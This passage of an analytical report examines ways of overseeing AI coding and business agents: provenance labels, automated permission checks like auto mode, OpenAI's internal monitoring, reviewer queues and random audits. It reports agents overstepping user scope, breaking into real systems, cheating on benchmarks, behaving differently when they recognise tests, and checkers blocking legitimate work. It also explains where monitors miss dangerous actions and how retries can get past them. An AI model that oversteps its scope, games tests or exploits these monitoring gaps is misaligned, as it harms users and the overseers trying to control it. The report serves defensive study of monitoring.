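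This leads to over-tainting, where a program marks so much that the mark no longer separates risky actions from safe ones. In the earlier payment library example, the agent fetched the release notes before it edited any files or ran any tests, so every later action would be marked, however routine. In one of the imaginary organisation's 300,000-token sessions, a web page opened in the first minute could cause hours of work to be marked.

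Li and colleagues tested a component of their system, PACE, that blocks risky actions whenever untrusted data has a recorded path to them. Used alone on a sample of AgentDojo cases, the component cut attack success from 37.4% to 0%, but task completion fell from 76.8% to 13.6%. On AgentDyn, task completion was 0%. If an organisation sent all those blocked actions to human reviewers instead, the reviewers would again have to approve almost everything.

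### Estimating which input mattered

To mark less as untrusted, a program has to work out which untrusted text influenced an action. One method is to rerun the model without the suspect text. If the new answer is just as good, the agent can use it and give it a more trusted label, because the model wrote it without seeing that text. Costa and colleagues mention research on this approach but left it out of FIDES for simplicity.

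*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which looks for traces of untrusted text in an agent's actions. It compares each sensitive tool call with earlier untrusted text, first for shared wording and then for similar meaning, because models often paraphrase what they read. If nothing matches, it uses another model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call had the text been neutral. This takes less compute than rerunning the step, but it relies on one model's guess about what another would have done. NeuroTaint also saves labels with the agent's long-term notes, so a figure stored on Monday can still be traced to its source when it appears in Thursday's report.

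Agent-Sentry compares an agent's action with earlier sessions. If payments have usually taken the account number from the user or the contact list, one that takes it from an email looks unusual. A statistical classifier decides 96% of actions, a list of known values decides a few more, and a language model decides the remaining 3%. The source of a value can matter more than the value. In one set of test tasks, the same email address was sometimes the person the user wanted to write to and sometimes a recipient chosen by an attacker. A list of approved addresses has to allow both emails or block both, whereas Agent-Sentry can check whether the user had asked to email anyone.

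PACE also checks whether the user authorized an action. It uses only the user's request to determine what the agent may do, for what purpose, with which resources and up to what budget. Text the agent reads later can't widen these permissions. An action influenced by untrusted data can still go ahead if the user's request covers it. In the AgentDojo sample, this check alone stopped every attack and left task completion at 64.6%, far better than blocking by path.

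Secrets raise the same difficulty in reverse, since anything an agent writes after reading a private record might reveal it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which labels records by owner. It inspects every attempt to write or share something, and the agent's model can't bypass this inspection. An isolated model then compares the outgoing text with the protected records, so the agent can still send messages that reveal nothing from those records.

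| System | Tested on | Bad cases that got through | Cost to harmless work | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 400 scenarios | 13 of 200 (6.5%) | 16 of 200 flagged (8%) | None |
| Agent-Sentry | 5,380 sessions | 3.2% | 3.6% blocked | None |
| PACE | AgentDojo, three models | 0% to 8.1%, for the worst type of attack | 0.4 to 2.9 points off task success | For recorded paths, in a stricter version than the one tested |
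| FlowSeal | Eight attacks | 0% to 3.3% of private items leaked | 72.4% of tasks completed, against 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence | For labelled data, until a model approves its release |

These rates can't be used to rank the systems, because each was tested differently. For NeuroTaint, a "bad case" is any case where untrusted text influenced a sensitive action, whether or not harm followed.

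Cai and colleagues also ran their scenarios through a version of FIDES that flags any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool. It raised 106 false alarms in 200 harmless scenarios, which is a good measure of over-tainting. It also missed 92 of the 200 real cases, but that figure is less convincing because 40 of the misses came from four of the 20 agent frameworks tested. The FIDES version raised no alarms at all on those four, which may reflect how the researchers connected it. NeuroTaint audits sessions after they end, so it can't stop a payment, but an investigator can use it to find which document to open. The audit takes about a quarter of a second per unit of execution.

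Agent-Sentry runs before each action and adds only 0.07 seconds to a session. It did much worse on the original tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which it hadn't seen in training, missing 9.1% of attacks and blocking 35.6% of harmless sessions. Many of those tasks require the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, so every detail of a legitimate payment comes from an untrusted source. At the imaginary organisation, with its assumed 1,000 sessions a day, nearly all harmless, that would raise the number of interrupted sessions from about 36 to about 356 a day. Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent to report where each value came from, and it can verify only part of that report.

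PACE's guarantee covers only the paths that the system has recorded, which excludes much of what a model rephrases. The version that Li and colleagues tested can also restore a blocked action if the permission check approves it. This explains how it completes so many tasks, but the guarantee that PACE has cut every recorded path no longer applies to a restored action. FlowSeal's proof holds until its isolated model classifies a message as revealing nothing, and after that it depends on the classification being correct.

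### False facts that contain no instructions

Much research on labels concerns planted instructions, but labels also apply to plain falsehoods. Kim and colleagues give the example of an attacker who supplies a value for a sensitive financial setting. Labels handle this better than a search for suspicious wording because they don't depend on wording. The printer's email contained a false statement about a bank account but no command to the agent, and the payment was still marked.

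Labels help much less when the user has told the agent to rely on the document. If the manager says "pay the bill in this file", a genuine bill and a forged one produce the same labels, so a strict rule blocks both and a rule that lets the user's request override the label allows both. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that a realistic fake invoice might get past Agent-Sentry. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that CaMeL's developers exclude this kind of payment from the attacks they aim to stop. The paper argues that when independent systems all fail on the same few cases, the cause is a limit of tracking information flow rather than a flaw in one design.

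That seems right, because labels can establish where the account number came from but not whether the printer really changed banks. Checking that takes a second source, such as the supplier list or a phone call.

Labels also help little when the harm is in what the agent writes. A research agent reads almost only untrusted pages, so its whole report is marked untrusted and no rule is triggered. Even FIDES can return a bad summary, because a planted email could cause the isolated model to leave everything out. The made-up hot dog contest would have passed every rule described here. Reviewers of reports can make better use of their time by checking claims against their sources through the provenance graph.

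### Sources with the wrong label

All these guarantees depend on someone assigning the correct labels. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although someone may have forwarded it since. Their threat model also includes the assumption that the user, the tools and the tools' descriptions are trustworthy, so a malicious tool description would start out with a trusted label.

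Labels can also be lost when data is saved for later use. Suppose an agent updates the supplier list from an email in February. If the program saves the new account number without its label, the number will be treated as trusted in March, and the payment will go through unchecked. NeuroTaint stores labels with the data, which would prevent this, but only if every system that handles the data preserves them.

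Results for FIDES conflict on WASP, the browser benchmark on which no attacks succeeded against Prudentia. Li and colleagues found that between 24% and 40% of attacks succeeded against FIDES, while Kolluri and colleagues say it performs similarly to Prudentia. A system with fixed rules shouldn't vary that much, so the two groups probably labelled the pages differently or wrote different rules.

One advantage of labels is that people can check them. A company whose agents use, say, 40 tools would have about 40 labelling decisions to review, plus exceptions, and wouldn't have to repeat the work for every page. When unsure about a source, it can mark it as untrusted and accept more interruptions. Costa and colleagues also suggest that a program could upgrade a document to trusted if an automated scan finds no injections. That would reduce interruptions but make the guarantee only as reliable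 as the scan.

### Deciding what to endorse

When an agent has good reason to act on marked data, a person or a rule has to endorse the data by explicitly accepting it as trusted for one use. Prudentia can request this endorsement before it reads a document. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email contains ten tasks that each require a consequential action, and endorsing the email once replaces ten separate approvals.

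But one endorsement covers more actions than one approval does. If the email contains nine real tasks and one planted task, a reviewer who skims it will authorise all ten. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people stop every action caused by a planted instruction, which is optimistic given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers refused. Approval fatigue could return even with fewer prompts, and each prompt would have higher stakes. However, fixed rules, rather than the model, determine when Prudentia prompts a person, so a planted instruction can't prevent the prompt from appearing.

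Endorsing a single value is safer than endorsing a whole document. The manager needs to vouch only for the account number and the amount, not for the printer's whole email. A good request would show both values with their sources, next to any corresponding values in the company's own records.

A rule can often make the comparison. Suppose the imaginary organisation's agents pay 200 invoices a day, and in 195 cases the account matches the supplier list and the amount matches a purchase order. Without endorsement by rule, all 200 payments would carry the mark, and each of the five reviewers would see 40 requests a day. Endorsement by rule would leave five requests a day for the whole team, all for payments where the account or amount didn't match. Reviewers could spend 18 minutes on each and finish in an hour and a half. The supplier list would then need protection, so a person should approve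 every change to an account number on it.

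## Using automated triage to decide what reaches a person

A rule can compare an account number with a supplier list, but deciding whether an agent tidying up a project should delete a particular folder takes a judgement about what the user wanted. A busy organisation's agents may need tens of thousands of such judgements a day. Triage leaves most of them to software, which allows some actions, blocks others and sends the rest to a person.

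### Cheap checks on everything, costly checks on the rest

Triage systems often work in stages. A quick, cheap check examines every action and passes on only the ones it finds suspicious, and a slower, more expensive check examines those. If the quick check costs $c_1$ per action, the careful one costs $c_2$, and the quick check flags a share $s$ of all actions, then

$$\text{average cost per action} = c_1 + s\,c_2$$

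If a careful check costs 20 times as much as a quick one (an invented ratio) and the quick check flags 8.5% of actions, then running the quick check on every action and the careful check only on flagged ones costs 2.7 times as much as the quick check alone. Checking every action carefully would cost 20 times as much.

The careful check runs only on what the quick check flags, so it can't catch anything the quick check missed, and it can wrongly clear real problems that were flagged. Designers therefore tune the quick check to flag too much and rely on the careful one to clear the false alarms.

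Filtering in stages also makes very large archives searchable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access narrowed them to 9.2 million, or 1.9%, for Claude to read.

### How auto mode sorts actions

Auto mode is the automated check in Claude Code that did so much better than Anthropic's paid testers. It sorts each action the agent proposes:

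| Stage | What it handles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | Reading and searching files, and narrow actions the user has approved in advance | The action runs |
| Project edits | Changes to files in the project folder | The action runs, and version control lets the user reverse it |
| Fast filter | Everything else, such as shell commands, web requests and starting a subagent | The action runs, or goes to the reasoning check |
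| Reasoning check | Whatever the fast filter flags | The action runs, or the agent gets a refusal with a reason |

Auto mode also scans tool results for planted instructions. If it finds any, it adds a warning that the agent should treat the text as suspect and follow the user's request.

Auto mode disables user rules that allow almost every command, because those rules would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

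The fast filter answers with a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to err towards blocking. The reasoning check receives the same text with a different final instruction, so the provider can reuse nearly all of the cached prompt. Both apply more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running code from strangers and interfering with other people's work. There are a few exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists. The final step is to decide whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic instructs the check to read requests narrowly, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" is treated as a question rather than permission to act.

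When the main agent delegates a task to a subagent, the instruction appears where a user's message would, so every task looks as though a person had asked for it. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, and reviews the subagent's actions before the main agent receives the results.

When auto mode refuses an action, the refusal normally goes to the agent, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. Auto mode involves a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends the session instead. People therefore see very little of what auto mode flags. In August 2026, Anthropic also barred auto mode from ever approving certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command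 personally.

### What the classifier gets to read

Anthropic gives the fast filter and the reasoning check only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It withholds tool results, which could contain planted instructions, and the agent's own explanations. An agent might argue, for example, that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier, and a check that read the argument might accept it.

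When Anthropic also showed the check the agent's explanations and the tool results, it got worse at spotting overreach, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. When the check saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest cases but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

A check that reads only a command's text can't always tell what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to delete old build files and rebuild a program. Another file in the project determines what "clean" deletes. In one of the paper's two example projects, it deletes only the build files, but in the other, the same command deletes the source code and its history.

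Caper, a system built by Wu and colleagues, runs an agent's command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records what it does. A model then reads a report of a few kilobytes on files changed, passwords read and connections attempted. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the earlier state. Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of 102 matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

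One of the six was auto mode, but it ran on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own, so its result is weak evidence of how the product performs for customers. Caper also can't undo an email or a payment. It disables network access during the trial run, so it suits commands that change files much better than actions that reach other people.

Anthropic has taken a small step in the same direction. Auto mode's check now receives a few facts from the surrounding software, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. A program can supply facts like these without passing the check a whole web page that a stranger might have written.

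### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic measured the fast filter alone and then both stages together:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real actions that overstepped | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning check removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases about 11% of the real overreach that the fast filter had caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't asked it to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt to fix this but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

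The 17% is uncertain (roughly 9% to 30%) because it rests on only 52 cases, and how Anthropic collected them may matter as much as their number. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. If unnoticed overreach is also harder for a model to detect, 17% is too low.

### Outside tests of auto mode

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets of attacks,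 the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic doesn't say whether the new version also blocks more harmless actions, so some of the gain may have come from judging actions more strictly.

A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether planted instructions could lead an agent into serious harm such as financial fraud. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But even with permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The test is more informative about a similar automated check in Codex, which cut the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

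Auto mode did much worse in an independent test on vague requests. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used 128 tasks such as cancelling computing jobs and deleting old files, in which the user left part of the permitted scope unstated. No attacker was involved. Each product checked the actions its own agent proposed:

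| Product | Out-of-scope actions it approved | Authorised actions it blocked | Approved after the scope was stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20% to 26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% |

None of the three checks blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything it had read. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's. The answer key allowed only the user's own files, but the user hadn't said so.

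Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating whose files the agent could change and in which systems. False alarms fell to 2% or 3%, along with the misses. When the agents repeated all the tasks with these sentences, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete, which a real user's instructions rarely are. Even so, an organisation could write a few standing limits, such as "delete only files that belong to the person who asked", for much less than a better model would cost.

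### OpenAI's monitoring of its own models

Auto mode holds an action until its check is complete, whereas OpenAI's internal monitoring lets the model continue while the checks run. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that in March 2026 OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviewed sessions only after they had ended, then sent suspicious cases to people. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that by July the company had added monitoring of whole sessions, because a model built for long tasks had failed in ways that its earlier tests missed.

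OpenAI announced a larger system in August, after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The system starts with activation classifiers, small detectors that read the numbers inside a model at every token it produces. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes simple detectors of this kind as just starting to be used in production.

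The detectors pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power the further a case goes. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

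Together the two limits allow about an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause, during which an agent can take hundreds of actions. OpenAI therefore also isolates these workloads from the internet and from one another. Its rule for doubtful cases is still a good one, because activity stops unless somebody can establish that it is safe.

The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, a stronger model, it covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models use, though this varies widely between workloads. For the imaginary organisation, with its assumed 1,000 sessions a day, that would be about as much computing as 200 more sessions. OpenAI didn't say what share of its total computing it monitors, according to The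 Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The announcement also gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't judge what the extra computing achieves.

### How many flags would be real

The share of flags that are real depends on the base rate, which is how common dangerous actions are before any check.

Suppose the imaginary organisation adopts auto mode's check but sends each flag to a person instead of back to the agent. Assume its agents take 50,000 gated actions a day and that 5 of them are dangerous. (Gated actions include routine commands and web requests, so they greatly outnumber the 3,000 consequential actions assumed earlier.)

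| Per day | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions flagged, of 49,995 | 4,250 | 200 |
| Dangerous actions flagged, of 5 | 4.67 | 4.15 |
| All flags | 4,254 | 204 |
| Precision, the share of flags that are real | 0.1% | 2% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Review time at an assumed five minutes per flag | 354 hours | 17 hours |

With a base rate $b$, a miss rate $m$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, precision is

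$$\text{precision} = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}$$

Here $b$, the share of actions that are dangerous, is 1 in 10,000, so a false-alarm rate of 0.4% produces about 48 false alarms for every real one. The same check would have a precision of 17% if 50 actions a day were dangerous, and 68% if 500 were. Its precision is low partly because the agents rarely take dangerous actions.

The five reviewers have 30 hours a day together, enough to handle the flags that pass both stages but not those from the fast filter alone, which would take 59 people. Without the reasoning check, the system would catch about one more dangerous action every two days, but each would take some 650 more hours of review. The 17-hour estimate is also uncertain because of chance. About 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls is consistent with a true rate between roughly 0.3% and 0.5%, which would mean 12 to 23 hours of work.

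Each reviewer would see about 41 flags a day, usually with at most one dangerous action among them. People miss more of what they rarely see, so this is close to the worst case for human attention. If the reviewers recognised 60% of the flagged dangerous actions (another assumption), they would stop 2.5 a day. If the check blocked everything it flagged, it would stop 4.15. In this example, giving people the final say would make the organisation less safe but could let 200 harmless actions a day go ahead.

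Anthropic sends refusals to the agent largely because a false alarm then leads to just one retry, and the agent usually finds another way to do the job. But retries also give a dangerous plan more chances to pass. If an agent made three equally dangerous attempts and each had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would get through 43% of the time. That estimate is probably too high, because agents often change course after a refusal and a check that has refused an action tends to refuse a near copy.

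*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts on Anthropic's own site, describes how some companies choose which actions still go to a person. An engineer at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. One at Gusto goes back to approving each tool call when an agent works on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro had earlier built a system in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. At 50,000 gated actions a day, such a system would send people 5,000 requests, which would take over 400 hours to review.

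In the same accounts, about 10% of sessions at Gusto include a refusal by auto mode, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check is useful. In the imaginary organisation, false alarms alone would produce a refusal in about 18% of sessions if they occurred at random. A count of refusals therefore can't show whether a check is useful or overcautious. Someone has to review a sample of them and record how many were right.

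### When flags arrive faster than people can answer

If the imaginary organisation doubled its agents, it would get 408 flags a day, which would take 34 hours to review. The reviewers would fall behind by about 48 flags every day. Backlogs would form well before that point, though, because flags arrive unevenly. A reviewer who has nothing to do at ten o'clock can't use that time to review the six flags that arrive at once at eleven. The busier the team is on average, the less spare time it has to clear a backlog before the next burst.

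The waits below are estimates of long-run averages from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. They assume that flags arrive at random during working hours, that review times vary widely around five minutes, and that all five reviewers share one queue.

| Sessions a day | Flags a day | Review hours needed | Share of reviewers' time | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
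| 1,000 | 204 | 17 | 57% | Half a minute |
| 1,500 | 306 | 26 | 85% | 4 minutes |
| 1,700 | 347 | 29 | 96% | 25 minutes |
| 2,000 | 408 | 34 | 113% | Grows without limit |

Adding 200 sessions to the original 1,000 would barely lengthen the wait, but going from 1,500 to 1,700 makes it about six times as long. A manager who checked only whether the team finished its work each day would see no warning, because the reviewers still have an hour to spare at 1,700 sessions.

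Real queues would probably be worse, because one confused agent can trigger several flags in a few minutes and agents also work at night. Vorwerck describes one at Nuro that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. If a third of the imaginary organisation's 204 flags arrived overnight, an agent that raised one at 10 p.m. would be idle until morning, when the reviewers would need over an hour to clear all 68.

The organisation has to decide what happens to a flag that nobody answers. If flagged actions go ahead after a time limit, some will go ahead without review on the busiest days. It is safer to refuse the action or pause the activity; OpenAI's rule is to pause. Reviewers should also take flags in order of possible harm, so that a payment to a new supplier doesn't wait behind forty test commands.

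Making the check less sensitive to relieve a nearly full queue increases misses, which nobody sees. Cutting false alarms from 0.4% to 0.2% would halve the work without increasing misses, and clearer statements of scope might achieve this. Shorter reviews would also help. A reviewer might need five minutes to judge a script but only one to judge a report like Caper's, which shows that the script read a password file and tried to connect to the internet.

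### Should models check other models?

Developers now typically use one frontier agent to monitor another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The main argument for this is that the alternative is often a tired person or no check at all. Auto mode caught far more of the dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did. It can also read all 50,000 of the imaginary organisation's gated actions.

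Models don't tire, but they aren't perfectly consistent. Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code's check three times on the same 24 out-of-scope actions, with the same requests, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Critics worry most about shared blind spots. A checker trained on similar data to the agent may approve the agent's bad actions, and companies often use closely related models for both jobs. In Yang and colleagues' test, Qwen Code used Qwen 3.7 Max as both agent and checker. Shared errors can also make a second check much less useful. Two checks that each miss 17% of dangerous actions would together miss only 2.9% if their errors were independent, or one action a week in the running example. If they made exactly the same errors, the organisation would still miss about six a week.

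A checker from another company would solve only part of this. Yang and colleagues gave the same recorded actions to nine models. Under the original vague requests, even the setting that best separated good actions from bad missed 29% of the out-of-scope ones. All the models lacked the same information, so they failed on the same kind of case whatever their training. The human testers also tended to overlook the same things as auto mode. They refused 15% of the dangerous commands it caught but only 5% of those it missed.

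Stronger checkers don't reliably help. With more capable models from the same vendors, the checks in Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but the stronger model had declined to answer any of the 197 requests at the reasoning stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. False alarms on 224 harmless actions from other tasks rose from 23 to 134, so the lower miss rate alone doesn't show that the check improved.

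A checker can also be misled by what it reads, which is why Anthropic shows its own checker so little text. But withholding text can leave out facts the checker needs. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name is in an earlier tool result. In Yang and colleagues' comparison across models, checkers that knew the permitted scope but couldn't see tool results missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when they could see them. No attacker had planted anything in those results, so the comparison doesn't measure the risk of reading them. A program could look up the owner and give the checker only that fact, which would keep most of the benefit, at least where the organisation knows in advance which facts matter.

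Models also increasingly recognise tests. In an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If agents behave differently in tests, a monitor's error rates measured there may not hold in ordinary work.

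Experts disagree about how far all this undermines monitoring. AISI interviewed 25 of them for its May 2026 report, and some doubted that watching an agent's actions without its reasoning would be enough to prevent harm. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, concludes that existing methods largely work for today's systems but depend on properties that may not last, such as models reasoning in readable text. By December, AISI's own tests had shown many of those properties weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself.

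The evidence supports using a model rather than an overloaded reviewer to check routine actions. It gives much less support for assuming that a measured error rate will stay the same. Anthropic's 17% error rate applies to one checker, Sonnet 4.6, judging the agents of early 2026. An organisation would need to measure the rate again whenever it changed the agent, the checker or the instructions its users give.

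## Auditing a sample of what nobody reviewed

After triage, the imaginary organisation's reviewers have dealt with 204 flagged actions, and the other 49,796 of the day's assumed 50,000 have gone ahead without human review. On the earlier assumptions, an average of 0.85 of those a day are dangerous. The organisation wouldn't know this figure, because the check doesn't flag the dangerous actions it misses, so someone has to look at actions that passed. The flags take 17 of the reviewers' 30 hours, and the remaining 13 hours are enough to examine 156 passed actions a day at five minutes each.

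### What a clean sample proves

If a share $p$ of the actions is bad, a randomly chosen action is fine with probability $1-p$, and $n$ of them are all fine with probability $(1-p)^n$. Therefore

$$\text{chance of finding at least one bad action} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

(This treats the choices as independent, which is accurate enough when the sample is a small part of the whole.)

The result depends heavily on $p$, which varies a lot in practice. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman described how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation searched its old test transcripts for agents that had solved a task by cheating. One type of cheating, looking up a newer version of the code, appeared in 0.1% of logs on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On an internal security benchmark, agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw in 4.8% of logs. The table compares these rates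 with the imaginary organisation's 0.85 misses in 49,796 actions.

| Random checks | 4.8% bad | 0.1% bad | 0.0017% bad (the organisation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 156 (one day) | Over 99.9% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 4,680 (30 days) | Over 99.9% | 99% | 8% |

A sample with nothing bad in it also limits how common bad actions can be. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and since $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small,

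$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the organisation finds no bad actions in a day's sample, the upper limit on the rate of bad actions is 3/156, or 1.9%, so there could still be about 950 a day. If it finds none in 30 days of samples, the limit falls to 0.064%, or 32 a day. If it finds one in those 30 days, the limit is about 4.7/*n* instead, or 0.1%.

All these limits are far above 0.85 bad actions a day. At that rate, a uniform sample, which gives every passed action the same chance of selection, finds a bad one about once a year. Showing by sampling alone that the rate is no higher would take about 176,000 checks that all find nothing bad, or three years of work.

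If the automated check broke completely, all five of each day's dangerous actions would pass, and uniform sampling would find only about one every two months. Sampling works much better for common faults. Wang and colleagues found harmful errors in 36.9% of the successful research transcripts they studied, so anyone who carefully read ten of those at random would have had a 99% chance of seeing at least one.

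### When the auditor misses things too

The formulas so far assume that reviewers recognise every bad action in the sample. If they recognise only a share $d$, the chance of finding at least one becomes $1-(1-dp)^n$, and $n$ checks are only about as effective as $dn$ perfect ones. The table uses two values of $d$, the 60% assumed earlier for the organisation's reviewers and the 13.6% that Anthropic measured for its paid testers.

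| Share recognised | Perfect checks the day is worth | Limit after a clean day | Limit after a clean month | Average time to find a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 156 | 1.9% | 0.064% | 1 year |
| 60% | 94 | 3.2% | 0.11% | 1.7 years |
| 13.6% | 21 | 14% | 0.47% | 7.6 years |

A careless audit can be worse than none, because a manager who sees 156 clean checks a day will assume that 156 actions were fine. The organisation should therefore calculate its limits from the share of planted cases its reviewers catch, and prefer a few careful checks to many quick ones. Doubling the time per check halves the number of checks reviewers can do in the same time, but the audit loses no statistical power if they also recognise twice the share of bad actions.

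Auditors also mistake harmless actions for dangerous ones. Participants in Yan's experiment blocked 5.9% of the actions that their task required. At that rate, the organisation's auditors would report about nine harmless actions a day, while a dangerous one would turn up once a year. A second person needs to confirm each reported action before it is included in any estimate.

### Drawing at random from a complete list

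An organisation that lets its agents pick the sample, with an instruction such as "send 1% of requests to a person at random", may not get the sample it asked for. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) tested four models that handled customer requests under a policy of sending about 1% to human review, chosen at random and regardless of content. When the requests had no identifying numbers, the models selected none of 384. Random selection at a 1% rate would give that result about 2% of the time.

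When the requests had numbers or codes, the models selected 78 out of 2,304, always by a rule that anyone could predict. They chose either request numbers divisible by 100 (or by 200, when the policy asked for 0.5%) or codes below some threshold. The researchers had designed the codes to expose such patterns, so 78 isn't a normal rate. An ordinary program with a random number generator should draw the sample after the actions have run, and the agent shouldn't be able to see the result.

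The program can sample only from the list it has. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests that it believed had involved internet access, and found three in which a model had broken into real systems. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that a wider search then found another, from January 2026. It wasn't on the first list, so no random sample of that list could have included it. Before sampling, the organisation should compare its list of actions with a record that the agents don't write, such as its mail gateway's log.

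Even a small gap in monitoring can matter if the actions it leaves out aren't a random sample. According to IT Brief UK, less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic was outside its monitoring in March 2026, mainly in custom or local setups. For the imaginary organisation, 0.1% would be 50 actions a day. If 1.7% of those were dangerous, the gap would contain as many dangerous actions as the check misses among all the monitored ones. That is a very high rate, but people probably build custom setups for unusual work.

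### Spending more checks where misses are likely

Most of a uniform sample goes on test commands and package downloads. Stratified sampling divides the actions into groups, called strata, and takes a separate random sample from each, so that the riskier groups can get more attention. Suppose the organisation gives every action a risk score, and 80% of its misses lie in the riskiest 2% of passed actions. (Both the score and the 80% are assumptions.)

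| Per day | Riskiest 2% | Other 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Passed actions | 996 | 48,800 |
| Misses among them | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Checks | 136 | 20 |
| Chance of selection for each action | 13.7% | 0.04% |
| Average time to find a miss | 11 days | 39 years |

With the same 13 hours of work, reviewers now find a problem about every 11 days instead of once a year, or about every 18 days if they recognise 60% of the problems they see.

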